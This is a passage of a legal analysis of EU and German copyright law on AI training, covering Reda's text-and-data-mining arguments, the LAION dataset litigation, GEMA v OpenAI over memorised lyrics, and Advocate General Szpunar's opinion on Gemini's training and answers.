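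Reda's main reply to Infojustice starts from rightsholders' complaint that they can't tell whether developers have used their works. Initiative Urheberrecht itself wants them to have a right to find out. He asks how sharing a model can make works available if the people who receive it can neither access those works nor discover what they are. This argument is convincing for most works, because a model that has memorised a small fraction of its training data gives nobody access to the rest.

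The reply is much weaker for a memorised book. Someone who can get long passages of a novel out of a model has access to those passages, even if other authors can't tell whether the developer used their books. The model's lack of a catalogue doesn't help the reply much, since a website can publish a novel without announcing it. A company could still argue that text isn't available to the public if users can extract it only with considerable effort and despite the company's safeguards. That argument is stronger for a model that stays on the company's servers than for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the parameters can run them without the company's filters.

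Reda's position on open source AI relies on the rule that developers may not publish the works they train on. That rule also counts against publishing a model that contains a retrievable novel, which is a problem for his position. Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates before training, but they would have to show that this works for the model they release.

### Copilot and the question of output

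In his 2021 article, Reda argued that copying a short excerpt matters legally only if the excerpt is original enough to qualify for protection. Otherwise, two programmers who both wrote "i = i+1" would be in conflict. He thought the snippets that Copilot reproduced were unlikely to be original enough. TechnoLlama's *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright?* describes a GitHub paper which found that Copilot could suggest existing code about 0.1% of the time. A single programmer would rarely see such a suggestion, but a popular tool would produce many of them across all its users.

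Readers objected in the comments under Reda's article that Copilot had reproduced a distinctive passage from the video game Quake III, whose makers had released its code under the GPL. The passage is a famous shortcut for calculating an inverse square root, and Copilot's copy included the original programmers' comments. One reader argued that the passage must be original enough for protection because so few people could have written it. Difficulty isn't quite the test, since copyright protects creative choices, and it covers the code as written but not the mathematical method. Still, the passage is a far better candidate for protection than "i = i+1". The example doesn't contradict Reda's rule about short excerpts, but his confidence about Copilot's snippets looks premature.

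He also argued that Copilot's output could not be a derivative work of its training data. Copyright protects only intellectual creations, and a machine is not a creator, so he reasoned that its output is not a work and belongs to the public domain. This explains why nobody acquires a new copyright in the output, but it doesn't show that the output doesn't infringe existing copyrights, since a photocopier is not a creator either and its copies can infringe.

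Another reader asked what would stop someone from training a model so closely on the Beatles' catalogue that it reproduced the songs almost exactly, and then declaring the results public domain. A nearly exact copy of a song contains a lot of protected expression, so Reda's point about original excerpts answers the question, although his argument about derivative works does not.

Permission to train would therefore not settle whether an output infringes. Stieper explains that if output recognisably contains protected elements of a training work, nobody may exploit it without the rightsholder's consent, and the mining exceptions don't change that. Suppose a developer lawfully copies the ferry story, whose author never opted out, and the model later gives a user three pages of it. Those pages may still infringe. If the author had opted out and the model then wrote a new story about a different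 harbour, the developer would have copied the original unlawfully, but that alone would not make the new story infringing.

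## What the courts have decided

Neither the Court of Justice nor Germany's Federal Court of Justice has yet ruled on whether Article 4 covers the training of a generative model. Lower German courts have ruled on two related questions, one about a dataset that others could use for training and the other about song lyrics that a trained model could repeat. An adviser to the Court of Justice has discussed training directly, but he thinks the Court can decide that case without addressing it.

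### One photograph among 5.85 billion

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, offered a picture through a stock photo agency, which showed a preview of it online. The agency's website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". LAION, a German non-profit association, still downloaded the preview in the second half of 2021.

In a press release, the Federal Court of Justice described how LAION built its dataset. CEPIC, a picture industry association, published the release in English as *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). LAION started from an American dataset of image addresses and descriptions. It downloaded the images and used software to check whether each one matched its description. It discarded the poor matches and put the addresses and descriptions of the remaining images into a new dataset, which it gives away free. The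 new dataset lists 5.85 billion image-text pairs but doesn't contain the images themselves. Kneschke sued for an injunction over the copy LAION had made during this process.

The case is therefore about building a dataset, and Kneschke's claim does not depend on whether anyone later used it to train a model. The dataset resembles what Reda recommends to open source developers, because it lists where to find the works without distributing them. The courts could therefore focus on reproduction and set aside the question of making the works available to the public.

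The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024 (310 O 227/23). It relied on the research exception, which has no opt-out, so it did not have to decide whether the agency's terms counted as an opt-out. It still suggested that an opt-out in ordinary language might be enough.

On 10 December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal (5 U 104/24), this time under both exceptions. It reasoned that comparing a picture with its description was already mining, because whether the two match is information. The court considered it irrelevant whether the later training of generative models is also mining. It also classed creating the dataset as applied research. Commercial developers can use the dataset, but the court thought this was inherent in an open source approach, where everyone gets the results. It found no undue harm to Kneschke's interests under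 the three-step test.

A German appeal court has accepted that the general exception allows someone to copy a protected work from the open web without a licence to build a dataset suitable for generative AI. This supports what Reda wrote about scraping in 2021, but the court did not extend it to training a model on the dataset. Stober already concedes that developers may collect training data, so he and Dornis could accept much of the judgment while still objecting to the training.

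The research exception also helps companies less than it might seem. A company that trains on the pictures needs its own legal basis for downloading them again. This will normally be the general exception, which requires the company to respect any opt-outs.

### When an opt-out is machine-readable

The two Hamburg courts differed over the agency's terms. The Regional Court thought it somewhat contradictory to let companies develop ever better models for understanding text and then excuse them from using such models to read a website's terms. Recital 18 of the directive, which the law firm Slaughter and May quotes in its guide to training data, gives this view some support because it mentions a website's "terms and conditions". Website owners usually write their terms in ordinary sentences, so the phrase would be odd if only code counted.

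The Higher Regional Court considered what technology could do when LAION made its copy. According to CEPIC, the court found that Kneschke had not shown that the agency's natural-language reservation was machine-readable in the second half of 2021. The rightsholder therefore has to prove that a reservation was machine-readable at the time of copying. The court did not establish that ordinary language can never be enough. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so the same sentence on the same website might well bind a company that copies the picture in 2026.

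Judging the technology as of 2021 is fair to the developer, because otherwise copying that was lawful when it happened could become unlawful when software later improved. It is less fair to the photographer. The legal effect of one sentence now depends on what other people's software could read in a particular half-year, and the photographer must prove this even though the company that runs a crawler knows it much better. The recital also mentions terms and conditions without any test of what software could read at the time.

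One reply is that the agency could have objected more simply by using robots.txt. In July 2021, Reda named it as a means of opting out, and LAION downloaded the preview in the second half of that year. This is a good answer to the agency but a weaker one to Kneschke, because a photographer who sells through an agency doesn't control its robots.txt file.

Reda's reading of Article 4 doesn't depend on which Hamburg court is right, because he has always accepted that machine-readable opt-outs bind commercial developers. But if ordinary terms and conditions count as such opt-outs, his reading has less practical value, since developers may be unable to mine a large part of the web. The appeal judgment also fits his example from the open source debate, where a web page with all rights reserved had still not opted out of mining.

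### The hearing at the Federal Court of Justice

Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026 (I ZR 281/25). According to an AFP report published by Unternehmen-Heute as *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, stressed that only the dataset was at issue and that it didn't matter whether anyone had used it for training. Koch confirmed that the download was a reproduction, which left the question of whether an exception justified it.

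Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not mined anything, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data and LAION had compared one image with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining. The German statute supports LAION here, since Section 44b defines mining as the automated analysis of "one or more" digital works. LAION also made 5.85 billion of these comparisons, which is hard to call a small amount even though a computer made them one by one.

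Koch explained that the judges must refer any open questions about EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. They would decide Kneschke's claim after receiving the answer.

The courts had not ruled by 6 December 2026. At the hearing, the court put off announcing a date for its decision. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives the date as 17 December in its headline, but Zeitgeistish is a little-known news site and the court needs to confirm the date.

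A win for LAION might not help Reda much, because the judges could uphold the result under the research exception alone, without deciding on the general exception or the agency's opt-out. A win for Kneschke on the opt-out would not refute Reda's view either, because an opt-out matters only where the general exception would otherwise apply. A finding that LAION's comparison was not mining at all would damage his position most, because if checking a caption falls outside the definition, training will be much harder to fit inside it.

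### Song lyrics in a language model

GEMA, which manages rights for composers and lyricists in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA (42 O 14139/24). It dismissed part of the claim but ordered the defendants to pay 80% of the costs, according to Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's database of laws and judgments.

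The court treated the preparation of data, the model and its output separately. In lecture slides on the case, the law professor Achim Förster (2026) summarises what it held about each:

- Section 44b permits the copies a developer makes while preparing training data, for instance when splitting texts into tokens.
- Lyrics that the model has memorised are reproductions, and Section 44b does not cover them.
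- OpenAI is liable for infringing output, although users write the prompts.

According to the headnotes to LG München I (2025), which editors rather than judges wrote, a memorised work is physically fixed in the model and people can perceive it indirectly. The lyrics don't have to be in a separate file. It is enough that they have a fixed form in the parameters, even if training has broken them up among those parameters. The court thus rejected Stieper's view that a model is not a copy if an expert cannot find the work in it, and came closer to the comparison with a compressed video.

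The headnote on mining is broader. Under it, Section 44b covers copies made in creating the training material "but not" those made in training the model, because copies made in training do not serve only to prepare for mining. If this applies to all training, it contradicts Reda's main claim, since developers could build a dataset without a licence but would need one to train a model on it.

The reasoning is not very convincing when applied that broadly. It assumes that mining is separate from training. If adjusting the parameters is itself the analysis, as Text+ maintains, then the temporary copies that make it possible are made for mining. The ruling is much easier to defend if it concerns only memorised works, and Förster's summary ties the refusal to memorisation. Stieper also thinks the exceptions don't cover memorised copies.

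Even this narrower version creates a difficulty for Reda. Developers cannot know exactly which works a model will memorise until they have trained it, so mining that looks lawful could still leave some unlawful copies in the finished model. The risk is especially high for song lyrics, which are short and repeated on many websites. Most works in a training set carry less risk, but a company needs the whole model to be lawful before it can sell it.

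The judgment conflicts even more with Reda's argument that Copilot's output could not be a derivative work, since the Munich court held the operator liable for what its model produced. The ruling does not contradict his separate point about the originality of short excerpts, because a few lines of song lyrics can be original enough for protection.

The judgment comes from a court of first instance, and Förster reported in April 2026 that an appeal was pending. Förster also notes that some legal scholars agree with the court about copies inside the model.

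The same court went further on 31 July 2026, apparently in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. In LG München I (2026), it ordered a company to stop copying certain songs in the United States to train a music model, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts normally apply the law of the country where the copying happens, so this part of the order presumably rests on American law and does not affect Article 4. But it means that developers cannot avoid German courts just by training abroad.

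### The Advocate General's view of training

In the case closest to Reda's question, Like Company, which runs several Hungarian web portals, claims that Google used its news articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot. It also claims that Gemini reproduced the articles in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice (C-250/25).

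Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025) quotes the two questions the Hungarian judges asked about training. The first is whether training counts as reproduction when a model is built on "the observation and matching of patterns". The second is whether, if it does, Article 4 covers the copying of lawfully accessible works. An unqualified yes to the second question would settle most of the argument in Reda's favour.

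Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports that he considers both training questions inadmissible because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and because the special right for press publishers that Like Company relies on covers only the online use of their publications, which does not include training.

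Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, discusses training for completeness and concludes that the text and data mining exception generally permits the use of protected works to train a large language model. He warns at the start of the opinion that on hypothetical matters he will "sometimes express a provisional view only" and may refine it in later cases.

He first accepts that training involves reproduction, so developers need an exception. He then interprets Article 4 by its wording, context and purpose, and finds that it covers those reproductions. Reda's supporters would want him to use this method, because the breadth of the definition and the AI Act both favour their reading.

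He reaches the opposite conclusion from Lucchi on every part of the three-step test. He regards training as a special case, sees no conflict with the normal exploitation of works, and finds no unreasonable prejudice to rightsholders. He goes further than Senftleben, who had doubts about the last point.

Some of what Szpunar accepts about the market is hard to reconcile with these findings. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Thibault Schrepel (2026) finds that 34 of the opinion's 239 points assert something about the market, 18 of them without a source. The 34 include the statements that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. Lucchi could use both as evidence of a conflict with normal exploitation. Szpunar also points out that individual licences would involve considerable transaction costs and that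 copyright does not protect anyone from competition as such. The last point is a good one, and close to Senftleben's answer to the market dilution argument, but it addresses competition from new works, not the loss of fees for the copying itself.

The opinion is still the strongest judicial support Reda's reading has received. It covers the training of language models in general, whereas the Hamburg courts dealt only with a dataset. But it does not bind the Court of Justice, and the judges could follow it completely without endorsing its reasoning on training, because Szpunar advises them to find the training questions inadmissible. The ruling on Article 4 that the European Commission expects from this case now looks less certain.

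### His conditions and the chatbot's answers

Szpunar would permit training on two conditions, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals. Developers must have lawful access to the works, so they may not take them from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or circumvent technical protection. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs. Neither condition conflicts with Reda's argument.

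Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a form of opt-out, along with Google-Extended, a setting that websites can use to stop Google from using their content for its AI models. In his view, terms of use may also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. Much like the Hamburg appeal court's approach, this makes the answer depend on the technology and leaves it uncertain how anyone would prove what a crawler can interpret. To check whether developers respect opt-outs, he refers rightsholders to the training data summary required by the AI Act. The summary need not list every work, so an individual illustrator may not learn much from it.

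Schrepel doubts that publishers can refuse in practice. Szpunar thinks they are in a strong bargaining position because chatbots need news. But he notes that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may harm how it appears in search results. A publisher that depends on Google for readers can hardly risk this. The objection is weaker for training, because Google-Extended lets a site refuse training without leaving the search index.

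The opinion treats the chatbot's answers as a separate question from training, and as the one the Court should decide. When a user asks a question, Gemini can fetch current web pages and base its answer on them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Permission to train a model does not settle whether the provider may use a news article in this way.

Szpunar starts from the rule that publishers have no monopoly on facts, so a chatbot may report that a minister has resigned, even if its source is a newspaper. In his view, the publisher's reproduction right applies if the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, or if the answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's wording that the user no longer needs the original. If this happens systematically, the provider will generally also infringe the right of making available. The provider is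 responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it.

This fits Reda's distinction between reproduction and making available, and his view that short, unoriginal fragments should remain free. It does not support his 2021 argument about machine-made output. Szpunar was interpreting the press publishers' right rather than an author's copyright, but his test also depends on what the answer takes from the article, regardless of who or what wrote the answer.

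KIberblick reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to honour a common robots.txt signal against AI training. The signal does not cover the live retrieval of articles, so a newspaper that uses it may keep its work out of the next model, but chatbots could still summarise its latest articles.
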